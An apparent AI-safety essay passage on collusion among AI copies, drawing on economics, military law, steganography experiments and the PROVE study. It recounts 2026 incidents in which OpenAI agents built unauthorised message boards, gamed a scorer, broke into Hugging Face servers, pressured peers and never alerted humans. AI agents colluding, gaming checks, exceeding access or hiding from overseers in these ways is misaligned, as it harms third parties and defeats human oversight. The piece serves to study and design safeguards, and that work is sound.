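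The objection shows that capable systems could have a motive to collude, but they also need the means. Even a very capable system cannot keep a promise to another system if it forgets each question after answering it. Drexler also claims only that designers can build groups that do not collude, not that every group would be safe. The objection gets stronger as systems become more capable, because limits on communication and knowledge work only if the systems can't infer what nobody has told them. Copies already match one another's choices surprisingly well in simple games without communicating.

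Drexler's argument is much less reassuring for copies that confer. He has in mind question-answering systems with different training and opposing roles, whereas the drug company's copies share the same weights and each have an email tool. Giving them a channel removes the limit on communication and lets them find out who else is involved. If they use it repeatedly, they can also learn how the others behave. Having many copies still provides some protection, but only if they might defect separately.

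Some barriers to collusion can remain even among copies. Without a channel, copies cannot agree on anything that depends on new information only some of them have. Overseers can also rerun a copy from a saved state, vary what it sees, and check whether its account changes.

Overseers who read the channel may still miss collusion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Motwani and colleagues (2024), in which one model hid a message to another in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. OpenAI's GPT-4, now long out of date, got the message through undetected 26% of the time. Success rates rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked. Two copies that had read the same files would have this advantage over a watcher that had not.

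### Paying copies to inform

Overseers could try to break up collusion by rewarding any copy that exposes it. Suppose two copies each get 3 points if both stay silent and 1 point if both inform. If only one informs, it gets 4 points and the other gets none. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a copy gets one more point by informing, whatever the other does.

A copy might reason, however, that its twin will probably make the same choice. If the chance of this is r, silence is worth 3r points on average and informing is worth

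r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r.

Silence is then better whenever r is above two thirds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that some decision theorists recommend this way of reasoning, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. Others reject it because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. How a model reasons in practice may depend on its training.

The dilemma exists only if each copy cares about its own points. If both copies care about the same outcome, such as getting a dangerous drug withdrawn, it doesn't matter to them which session gets the reward, so a bribe gives them little reason to inform on each other. If that shared outcome is honest service to the overseers, they don't need a bribe to inform.

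### Side agreements at work

Economists have asked a similar question about employees since the 1980s. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models an owner, a supervisor and a worker. In the paper's example, the worker makes parts, some of which are faulty, and the supervisor checks a sample and reports to the owner. If the owner can see every payment between them, a fixed wage is enough for an honest report, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, the two do better by hiding the faults and sharing the gain.

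In the starkest version, the owner can observe only that the parts have arrived, so the supervisor's reports are worthless and the owner would do better not to hire a supervisor. If the owner can also observe something related to the parts' quality, the supervisor may still be useful.

Tirole expects most of the hidden rewards to be favours rather than money. As evidence he cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting office usually sided with their workers when managers wanted information. Long relationships make such coalitions easier to enforce, which Tirole thinks helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and some civil services move their staff around. Mookherjee (2009) explains in *Incentives in Hierarchies* that some earlier models had assumed supervisors report honestly.

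A copy that reviews other copies' work is in the position of the supervisor in Tirole's model, which suggests that the overseers need some evidence of the work's quality that does not come through that copy.

Side agreements can also benefit the employer. *Coalitions, incentives, and risk sharing* (Itoh, 1990) shows that this depends largely on whether workers can observe one another's effort. If they cannot, a side agreement only lets them insure one another against bad luck, which never makes the employer better off. If they can observe it perfectly, they can hold one another to working hard, and the employer may get the same effort at a lower cost. This holds, for example, when the workers' tasks do not affect one another and chance affects each task independently, and for some joint tasks if the workers are similar enough.

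*Team Beats Collusion* (Barlo and Özdoğan, 2012) gives a numerical example of a harmless secret agreement. One manager can raise a firm's average returns and another can reduce its risk, and the owner's best contract pays only the first to work hard. The two then agree privately that the first will pay the second to work hard as well. Both managers gain, and the owner's return is unchanged. With somewhat different numbers, such an agreement would leave the owner worse off.

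According to Barlo and Özdoğan's summary, *Regulating trade among agents* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1990) shows that side agreements between workers help the employer if each worker's results depend only on that worker's own effort, and if the random errors in measuring those results are not too closely correlated. If the errors are closely correlated, side agreements can do harm, because an employer can learn a lot by comparing workers affected by the same luck, and workers who coordinate can spoil the comparison.

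Applied to copies, this research gives reasons both for and against letting them hold one another to a standard. They are well suited to it because they are very similar and one copy can read another's full work log in seconds, which no human overseer can do. But copies make highly correlated errors, and comparing their separate reports is one of the overseers' best ways of noticing that something is wrong.

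The models also assume that the employer knows roughly what the workers want, which is more money for less effort, and can set their pay accordingly. Overseers do not know with any confidence what the copies want. The case for mutual monitoring is therefore strongest where the overseers can check the results, as with a program that passes or fails its tests. It is weaker for a decision to disobey, because the overseers may have no independent way to tell whether the copies were right.

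### Refusing together

US military law treats a joint refusal as a different offence from a lone one. Under Article 94 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit mutiny if they refuse orders "in concert with any other person" and intend to override lawful military authority. The maximum penalty is death. A service member who acts alone in wilfully disobeying an officer can be sentenced to death only in wartime. Article 94 also punishes anyone who witnesses a mutiny and does not take all reasonable steps to report it.

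One reason for the difference is that a commander can replace one soldier who refuses but not a whole unit. Overseers can likewise easily replace one copy that refuses, but not if all the copies have agreed to refuse. So H could be far above 3.5 for refusals.

A rule for copies based on the military model would let any copy refuse openly on its own, forbid copies to arrange a refusal together, and require them to report any invitation to do so. Copies then couldn't correct one copy's mistaken refusal through discussion, but this matters little if the refusal does little harm. The rule also wouldn't prevent a copy from mistakenly emailing the regulator, since it can do that alone.

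Civilian law, by contrast, can protect joint action. The US National Labor Relations Act protects many employees who act together over pay and working conditions, partly because one employee has little bargaining power alone. Whether a joint refusal deserves protection or punishment depends on how far we trust the people refusing and the people giving the orders. A unanimous refusal by copies may come from a single shared error, so it deserves less trust than one by people who reached their views separately.

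### Learning to approve each other's work

Copies can also stop checking one another without agreeing to. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang had designed earlier that year. Two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B worked together for ten rounds. In each round, each copy completed a task, such as analysing code or searching data, and then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule was to accept only after receiving the other's complete work log.

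But a log is usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long, and the copies can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule allows them only to reject. After each round, the copies learn whether their verdicts were correct, and each writes a private note that it can read in later rounds.

The other copy's work is correct 87% of the time, so a copy that follows the rule is told in most rounds that it was wrong. A correct verdict earns 10 points, so accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. One copy concluded in its notes, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then began to accept.

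Luo and colleagues call a round collusive if both copies accept without the log. This never happened in the first round. By the sixth round, every copy had accepted without the log at least once, and 65.0% of all rounds were collusive. Among the ten models that Shi and colleagues had tested on the same tasks, the collusion rate ranged from 14% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best on the tasks and colluded in 82% of rounds.

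Each copy apparently learned from the feedback, separately, that following the rule was not to its advantage. The copies do not seem to have made the bargain that the word "collusion" suggests. When Luo and colleagues paired an ordinary copy with one they had trained to follow the rule, the ordinary copy still accepted without the log 69% of the time, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. It got very few approvals in return, so it was not trading them. For an overseer who relies on the copies to check each other, the result is much the same as if they had made a bargain.

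An obvious remedy is to penalise a copy for accepting faulty work, but this works less well as the copies get better at their tasks. Suppose accepting earns +1 if the work is correct and −(1 + λ) if it is faulty, while rejecting earns −1 and +1 respectively. If the work is correct with probability p, blind acceptance still pays unless the extra penalty λ is at least

(4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty has to be about 11 at p = 0.87 and 196 at p = 0.99, because it becomes more tempting to stop checking a colleague as they become more reliable.

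Luo and colleagues instead rewarded copies during training for the evidence behind each verdict. A correct verdict based on the complete log gained a point, and a wrong verdict lost one. Accepting without the log lost a point however reliable the other copy was, while rejecting without it scored zero. They also rewarded each copy for getting its own task right, because copies trained without this reward became worse at the tasks.

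After 192 training games of six rounds each, the share of collusive rounds in ten-round games fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The copies' success at their own tasks barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. They still accepted 92% of the time when the complete log arrived, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. Collusion fell even though the feedback during the game was as discouraging as before. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained copy accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts.

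Limiting the copies' memory of earlier rounds also reduces collusion, as Shi and colleagues found. This fits Drexler's preference for one-off decisions and Tirole's warning about long relationships. But memory helps against the unilateralist's curse, because it can keep later copies from reopening a question that an earlier copy settled.

The training method needs a rule that a program can check, such as whether the full log has arrived. It could teach copies that confer about the trial data not to vote until they have received every relevant document. A program cannot as easily check whether those documents justify a letter to the regulator, and that is the judgment the whole group could get wrong together. Luo and colleagues also tested only pairs, whereas hundreds of agents took part in the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

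## What happened when AI agents opened their own channels?

In 2026, agents at OpenAI opened at least two large channels of their own and used both mainly to cheat on tests. On the channel researchers have studied most closely, agents sometimes talked one another out of a bad idea, but they also organised an attack on another company that was probably too large for any single agent to carry out. Nobody designed that channel for deliberation, so it is a poor test of orderly conferring, but it shows what copies did when they could confer freely.

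### A message board nobody had approved

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation. It left off some of its public products' safeguards to measure what the models could do.

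The fullest account of how the agents behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. OpenAI let them inspect its records. The agents all fetched software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave notes for one another there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

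By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal research model, so most of the group were copies in the strict sense. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

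Agents often ended up on the board because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks, but ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way.

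The agents on the board were a skewed sample of the copies running that week. Most had tasks they could not do and had gone looking for another way to pass. Tens of thousands of other copies never joined the discussion. Bostrom and colleagues raised the same problem with voting, because the agents able to take a step may be the ones that already favoured it.

### A shared mistake about the scorer

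The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how their work would be scored, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of opening the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

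OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, and the attack did not improve anyone's score.

Pooling cannot correct a shared error like this one. The agents had nearly all the same weights, had read or heard about the same paper, and drew the same wrong conclusion. Newcomers then picked it up from the board, where their first briefing might include a warning that the scorer was strict. Agents ran experiments to learn more about the scorer, but 70,000 messages did not settle the question because no agent knew how OpenAI had set up the test.

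Wijk and colleagues had an AI model list the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
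| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When required to assign each agent one main motive, the model labeled about 60 as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as trying to find solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and the two motives overlap.

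### How far to trust the record

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from the contents of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' private reasoning. Their first 285 or so transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, so OpenAI supplied a larger set. They then traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

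OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their material dates from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, although they state that the text notes any other removal important to their conclusions.

A bigger weakness is that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the investigators do not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm it. About 7% of the transcripts also contain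 small false entries that agents had made as experiments.

The totals for agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but counts of rare events, such as refusals, are less so. Quotations from the agents are better evidence than summaries of what they did, though GPT-5.6 Sol also found most of the quotations.

### How the agents decided

On 9 July a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, and the founder handed over its notes. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, though nobody had elected it leader. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. Unlike the safety leads in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, who had authority from a manager acting on human instructions, this agent had only a large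 budget and a good set of notes.

The agents also invented rules for working together. They used a "hold" to ask others to wait and a "veto" to block a proposal. Some shared files had an owner, and only the owner was supposed to change them.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a file disappeared and its owner did not answer messages. A second agent had a copy but wondered whether breaking the one-owner rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how a teammate had handled an earlier gap, announced a countdown, and put its copy in place when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The file was part of a plan to cheat, but an honest team could have used the same procedure.

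In another case, an agent made a riskier proposal and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it. It allowed about 40 seconds for replies, received none, and went ahead.

A rule that lets any agent veto a plan is cautious only if enough agents see the plan in time. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in a hundred would object. If hundreds of agents read the plan, a veto is almost certain, but if only five read it before the deadline, the chance of a veto is about 5%. If the deadline is short enough, the proposer in effect decides alone, as it would without the rule.

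Some agents also treated the absence of a hold as permission. One had obtained credentials for a cloud computing service, noted that there was no hold on using them, and apparently concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. Others ignored holds. One agent complained that somebody had changed its work despite its hold, and another complained that a peer had kept blocking a shared queue after several requests to pause.

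A message from an unknown agent could also override another agent's doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused because its instructions did not cover doing harm there. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no more right to approve the act than the first did.

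By 13 July agents had begun to worry about impersonation, since anyone could post under any name. At least 19 started signing their messages cryptographically, partly so that others could trust an order to hold or proceed. Within five days the agents had built versions of most of what a group needs to restrain its members or to collude: ways to recognise one another, share evidence and make decisions. They were much less successful at making members obey.

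### The email that nobody sent

One exchange is close to what supporters of conferring hope for. An agent found that it could send email from a computer outside OpenAI that the group had taken over. It considered politely asking the owner of a private dataset for access by email, but worried that this might be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). It described the idea on the board and asked the team to approve or veto it.

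One agent had doubts about sending an email and asked before acting. A second agent vetoed the email, reasoning that it would be unwanted contact or social engineering, and that this went beyond the task. The first agent noted, "Clear VETO, do not email", and seems to have obeyed. An agent acting alone might have sent the email.

But the veto covered very little. The agent that issued it has the same name as the agent that had found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for everyone to use. An agent with that name later found a way to get private data out of the company's servers. While the two agents discussed whether to send a polite email, both were using systems they had no right to enter, or helping others to use them.

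A group can evidently apply a moral concern carefully to one step of a plan without applying it to the plan as a whole. This may be partly because the agent that asked for advice chose the question. It asked whether it could send the email, and the group answered that question well.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments were likely to wreck the run of the agent that carried them out. The leading coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and urged them to volunteer. One early volunteer announced its test and never reported back. Other agents grew worried over the next ten minutes and then told everyone not to repeat the test. This is a benefit of a shared channel, because isolated agents could each have wrecked their runs with the same test.

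Other exchanges involved more pressure. One agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it apparently went through with the test. A third agent, which had a very large budget left, hesitated at first and concluded "Sacrifice rational" only after others urged it on.

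The agents did not always give in to pressure. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged that the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its task.

Wijk and colleagues saw hardly any free-riding. Agents usually shared what they found even when sharing didn't help with their own tasks. This matters for proposals to break up collusion by rewarding informers, because an agent willing to fail its task for its peers may be hard to tempt with a better score. But many of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so they may have thought they were giving up very little.

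### Why nearly everyone joined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In conformity experiments, models sometimes drop a correct answer because a majority disagrees. This agent kept the correct answer about what its task allowed but used its peers' behaviour as a reason to disregard it.

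Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use. OpenAI quotes other agents that walked away, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". It also mentions agents that took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Neither account gives a total number of refusals, but the participation figures suggest that they were rare.

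About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack until one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Hundreds more switched to the attack within hours. Any one of 1,200 agents could make a discovery that all the others could use, but an agent that refused to take part removed only itself and left hundreds to carry on. This has the structure of the unilateralist's curse, except that these agents were also pursuing an aim their overseers would have rejected.

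A majority vote among the agents on the board would probably not have stopped the attack, because most of them were willing to take part. If nine agents in ten are willing, a random panel of five approves the attack 99% of the time. The tens of thousands of agents that never found the board might have voted differently, and so might those on it if somebody had made them stop and consider the question.

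It is harder to tell whether the agents persuaded one another or would each have done the same thing anyway. Copies of one model with the same hopeless task might all choose to cheat without any contact, just as separate copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always interfered with a training run. The table of motives partly supports this explanation, since 97 of the 100 agents wanted to learn about the scorer, while only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour and 21 wanted to help their peers. The explanation also fits an earlier case from training, on 13 May, when an agent apparently acting alone used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a missing file.

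However, a message or example from other agents seems to have changed a decision in three cases: the order to "GO", the remark about peers and the pressure on volunteers. Nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks without the board, so the size of this influence is unknown.

The board clearly gave the agents the means to carry out the attack. Most of them would not have found the credentials or the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems by themselves, and a lone agent could not have run some of the experiments. So even if the board did nothing to make the agents willing, it made the attack much larger. The agents held back one email and warned one another off some dangerous tests, but together they broke into a company. This fits the worry that conferring may prevent small mistakes but lead to large ones.

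### Nobody told a human

Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that tried to alert people to the cheating or the attack, or thought about doing so. They found three to six that considered it and none that did it.

The agents gave ordinary reasons for not reporting problems. One thought that reporting some exposed credentials was not its task. Another recognised signs of a serious security breach and considered whether it could notify anyone, but concluded, "No user." The agents that thought they had no way to report did not search for one, although agents in the same group spent days looking for ways into other people's systems.

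Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. One saw a private key exposed in some logs and called on the other agents to contain the problem urgently. Reporting the leak was conscientious, but the agent reported it to the group that had probably caused it. Agents that had come to see the board as a reasonable authority had less reason to look for a human authority.

None of the 700 attackers alerted anybody. If each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that none would was about 1 in 1,100. Either the true rate was well below 1%, or the agents' decisions were so closely related that 700 of them provided little more protection than a few. Either possibility is a problem for overseers who rely on at least one of many copies to speak up.

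The attitude that something is another agent's responsibility, which also appeared in the experiments on teams, was enough to keep the agents quiet. The investigators saw no sign that a vote or threat did so. The agents might have reported the attack if OpenAI had given them an obvious way to do so, but they had none, so we can't tell from this incident.

Agents also rarely reasoned about hiding from people. They worked hard to deceive the automated scorer and get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only a few weak signs that they tried to avoid detection by people.

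### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: gaming the test, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It traces the unauthorised communication to training, where its models learn to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them through an approved tool. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this and began to improvise channels when the tool was missing.

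On 12 May an agent in training left a note in the software store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and realised they were not alone. Training then reinforced the habit. Serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became more common during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI had also trained that model specifically to persist and collaborate.

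This limits what we can learn from the incident about copies in general. An agent that has learned to accept work from a colleague may also accept it from a stranger on a message board, but a model trained differently might be more suspicious. Still, developers have commercial reasons to train models to work in teams, so agents like those in July may soon be common.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises several signs of trouble that the company missed or did not act on. An internal team noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the store as a message board, and decided the test did not need to stop. After the agents' traffic brought the store down on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the board. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

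Ending a run does not erase what its agents wrote. On 19 July, instances of a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain control of the store. A channel can therefore pass the results of misconduct to copies that took no part in it, and even to other models.

OpenAI monitors many of its models by having another system read their reasoning, but it did not do so in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also plans to reward models for stopping when a task is broken, and to train them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Training that distrust would address the mistake of the agent that took "GO" for an authorisation. But models that become too distrustful may also ignore a sound warning from a copy with better evidence.

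### A second channel, on a public wiki

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as an outlier that required a rare combination of events, which may be true of the full attack but not of the unauthorised channel. On 4 September 2026, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues) described about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on a German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only 20 times in ten years.

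Published counts vary because they cover different things. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on the wiki, while eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) says the figure of 18,000 covers several sites. The posts carried 3,700 different names, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), but agents chose their own names, so this is not a reliable count of agents.

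These agents had to look up facts on the web. A typical task had five questions, with plenty of time for the first and perhaps only 65 seconds for a later one. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they found a way to post and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and tell one another how to get around their restrictions.

The first posts, on 24 May, were mostly lists of useful links. On 16 June the agents began to message one another directly. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted about 13,000 edits by the agents in the week that followed. When the agents noticed that a human moderator had been deleting their pages, they began to make backup copies. Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after visitors from OpenAI's network first appeared on the site, and resumed only briefly in early July.

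Von Arx and colleagues believe that the wiki agents were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two episodes were unrelated. The wiki agents also faced short deadlines rather than impossible break-ins. So agents probably don't need a hopeless task to open a channel, and a chance to share answers may be enough.

However, the two cases are not fully independent evidence. They involved the same developer and began in the same month, so they may share an origin in training. People outside OpenAI can also learn less about the agents' judgment from the wiki, because they can read only the posts and not the agents' private reasoning. They can't tell how many agents had doubts, or how many found the wiki and left without writing anything.

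*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI knew about the wiki and kept quiet about it for weeks. Within days of the first reports, Fortune (2026) listed twelve more websites that the agents had reached, and *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) described volunteers who kept finding others. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar improvised boards among other companies' agents. Overseers who decide that copies of an AI should not confer may therefore have to actively prevent it.

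## Do human-run channels keep the benefit and avoid the danger?

A human-run channel can keep most of the benefit of conferring, because people can combine the evidence of copies that never contact one another. It also removes the copies' easiest way to plan together. Its main weakness is that it depends on the people who run it, who may be slow, mistaken or guilty of wrongdoing themselves.

### How an intermediary would work

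Suppose the drug company sets up an office that receives reports from all 500 copies. When a copy thinks it should write to the regulator, the case goes through five steps:

1. The copy holds back the email. It may openly refuse to continue with work it considers harmful, but it does nothing that nobody can undo.
2. It files a report containing the documents, where each one came from, how likely it thinks fraud is, and what might innocently explain the evidence. It writes this without seeing any other copy's report.
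3. People in the office group the reports by subject, trace the documents to their sources, and check how many copies read the same files and reported nothing.
4. They decide what to do. If the evidence justifies it, they write to the regulator themselves.
5. They tell all the copies what they decided, including copies that start later, so that the next one to open the file does not reopen the question.

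In the earlier example of three copies with three different documents, a vote would have been unanimous and probably wrong. The office would count the shared record only once, add the evidence from the three documents, and put the probability of fraud at 18%. It also knows how many copies have read the file, which a single copy can only guess.

The most optimistic copy can now only make a person look at the file. With five copies and a harmful step (V* = −1), the chance that at least one wants to act is still 58%, but if the reviewer wrongly approves such steps 10% of the time, the chance that the step goes ahead is about 6%. With a thousand copies it is 10%, and adding more copies does not raise it further. A good step almost always reaches the reviewer.

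This works only if the office decides each matter once. If ten reports about one file go to ten reviewers who decide separately, the chance that at least one wrongly approves the step is 65%, so the unilateralist's curse now applies to the reviewers.

The design follows Bostrom and colleagues' rule that agents in this position should defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so. This rule is easier to adopt than a new voting scheme because people already accept these institutions. Under the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought," agents can still disagree with the decision.

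Where no suitable institution exists, agents can create one. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the research.

Bostrom and colleagues see two limits to the rule. The institution may be biased, and deferring to it may only move the curse from individuals to institutions. If every scientist obeys national law, the country with the most favourable view of a risky technology decides for the world. AI companies could have the same problem. If copies from five companies all find the same leaked database, and each company runs its own office, the office most inclined to publish decides for all five.

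### Other ways to connect copies

An office staffed by people is the slowest of several possible arrangements. Overseers could instead let copies talk directly and log what they say, or have another AI system collect the reports and pass on what the copies need to know.

| | Direct channel | Logged direct channel | AI moderator under human control | Human-run intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence pooled | Only what copies choose to mention | Only what copies choose to mention | Most of it, if the moderator asks for it | Most of it, if people have time to read it |
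| Independence kept | Lost once copies start talking | Lost once copies start talking | Kept until the moderator replies | Kept until the office replies |
| Speed | Seconds | Seconds | Seconds or minutes | Hours or days |
| Visible to overseers | Little or nothing | All the words, but perhaps not their meaning | All the words, if overseers look | All the words, with a person reading them |
| Capacity for joint action | High | High, with some risk of discovery | Low, unless the moderator helps | Low for the copies, high for whoever runs the office |

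A log is of limited use if nobody can keep up with it. The agents on the July message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly one every six seconds. A person reading one a minute would need about 29 working weeks to get through them. A log still helps investigators afterwards, and the prospect of an investigation may deter some copies, but an investigation would come too late to stop the email to the regulator.

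An AI moderator could keep up, and it could collect evidence from every copy in a fixed format, which helped a great deal in the experiments on scattered facts. But a moderator with the same weights would have the same blind spots as the copies, and might have the same aims. It might also adopt their point of view, as GPT-5.6 Sol often did when it read the July transcripts. A model from another company would be safer, although the errors of different companies' models are still correlated.

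The best arrangement for a large deployment is probably for an AI moderator to sort and summarise the reports while people make the decisions and read a random sample of the originals. If people check 5% of the reports and the moderator has hidden or distorted 50 of them, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one. If the moderator has hidden or distorted only ten, the chance is 40%. Sampling is therefore better at catching a moderator that does this often than one that hides a single important report.

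### Nuclear keys and price surveys

The US armed forces have long used a two-person rule for nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. Normally a crew in another control centre must do the same.

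The two officers share a room and can talk for their whole shift, so the rule does not rely on keeping them apart. Either officer can stop a launch, but even together they cannot launch without the code that unlocks the missiles, which arrives with the order. Overseers could divide power among copies in the same way, so that any copy could block a step but taking it would require a human, even if every copy agreed.

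Two copies would be poorly suited to the two officers' role because they can make the same mistake. In the earlier model, each copy is wrong 10% of the time and there is a 60% chance that they make one shared judgment, so both approve a harmful step 6.4% of the time. If a person holds the second key instead and is independently wrong 10% of the time, the figure falls to 1%.

Antitrust law offers a closer precedent for the exchange of information. Hospitals have good reasons to compare wages and prices, but they could use the comparison to fix them. In guidelines they last revised in 1996, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that they would not normally challenge a survey of this kind if it met three conditions:

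- A third party, such as a consultant or a trade association, ran the survey.
- The hospitals' data were more than three months old.
- Each published figure combined data from at least five hospitals, none of which contributed more than 25% by weight, and nobody could work out what any one hospital charged or paid.

Companies in other industries also came to rely on these conditions. For copies, the equivalent would be an office that takes in detailed reports and sends back only its decision and the main reason for it, which is all the copies need. The office needs the details because an average of 500 opinions would hide the one memo that explains the situation. It would reply in its own words, because if it quoted the reports, a copy could hide a message to the others in the wording of its report.

 

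The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines, including this safe harbour, in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. Justice Department officials argued that algorithms can extract useful information about competitors even from old data, and that a third party can help firms coordinate instead of preventing it. Both arguments apply to copies, which may be able to infer a lot from a short reply. For example, a copy that was told "most of you wanted to report" would learn that it has allies.

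### An intermediary can organise collusion too

A theory supports the second of those arguments. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) studies players who let an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel, choose their actions for them. If a player leaves, a weak intermediary cannot punish them and the others carry on as before, while a strong one can direct all the others to harm that player as much as possible.

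In the earlier game about rewarding copies for informing, two copies get 3 points each if both stay silent and 1 each if both inform. If only one informs, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A weak intermediary cannot keep them silent, because each copy scores higher by informing, whatever the other does. A strong intermediary can, because a copy that leaves can guarantee itself only 1 point and so has reason to accept joint silence at 3.

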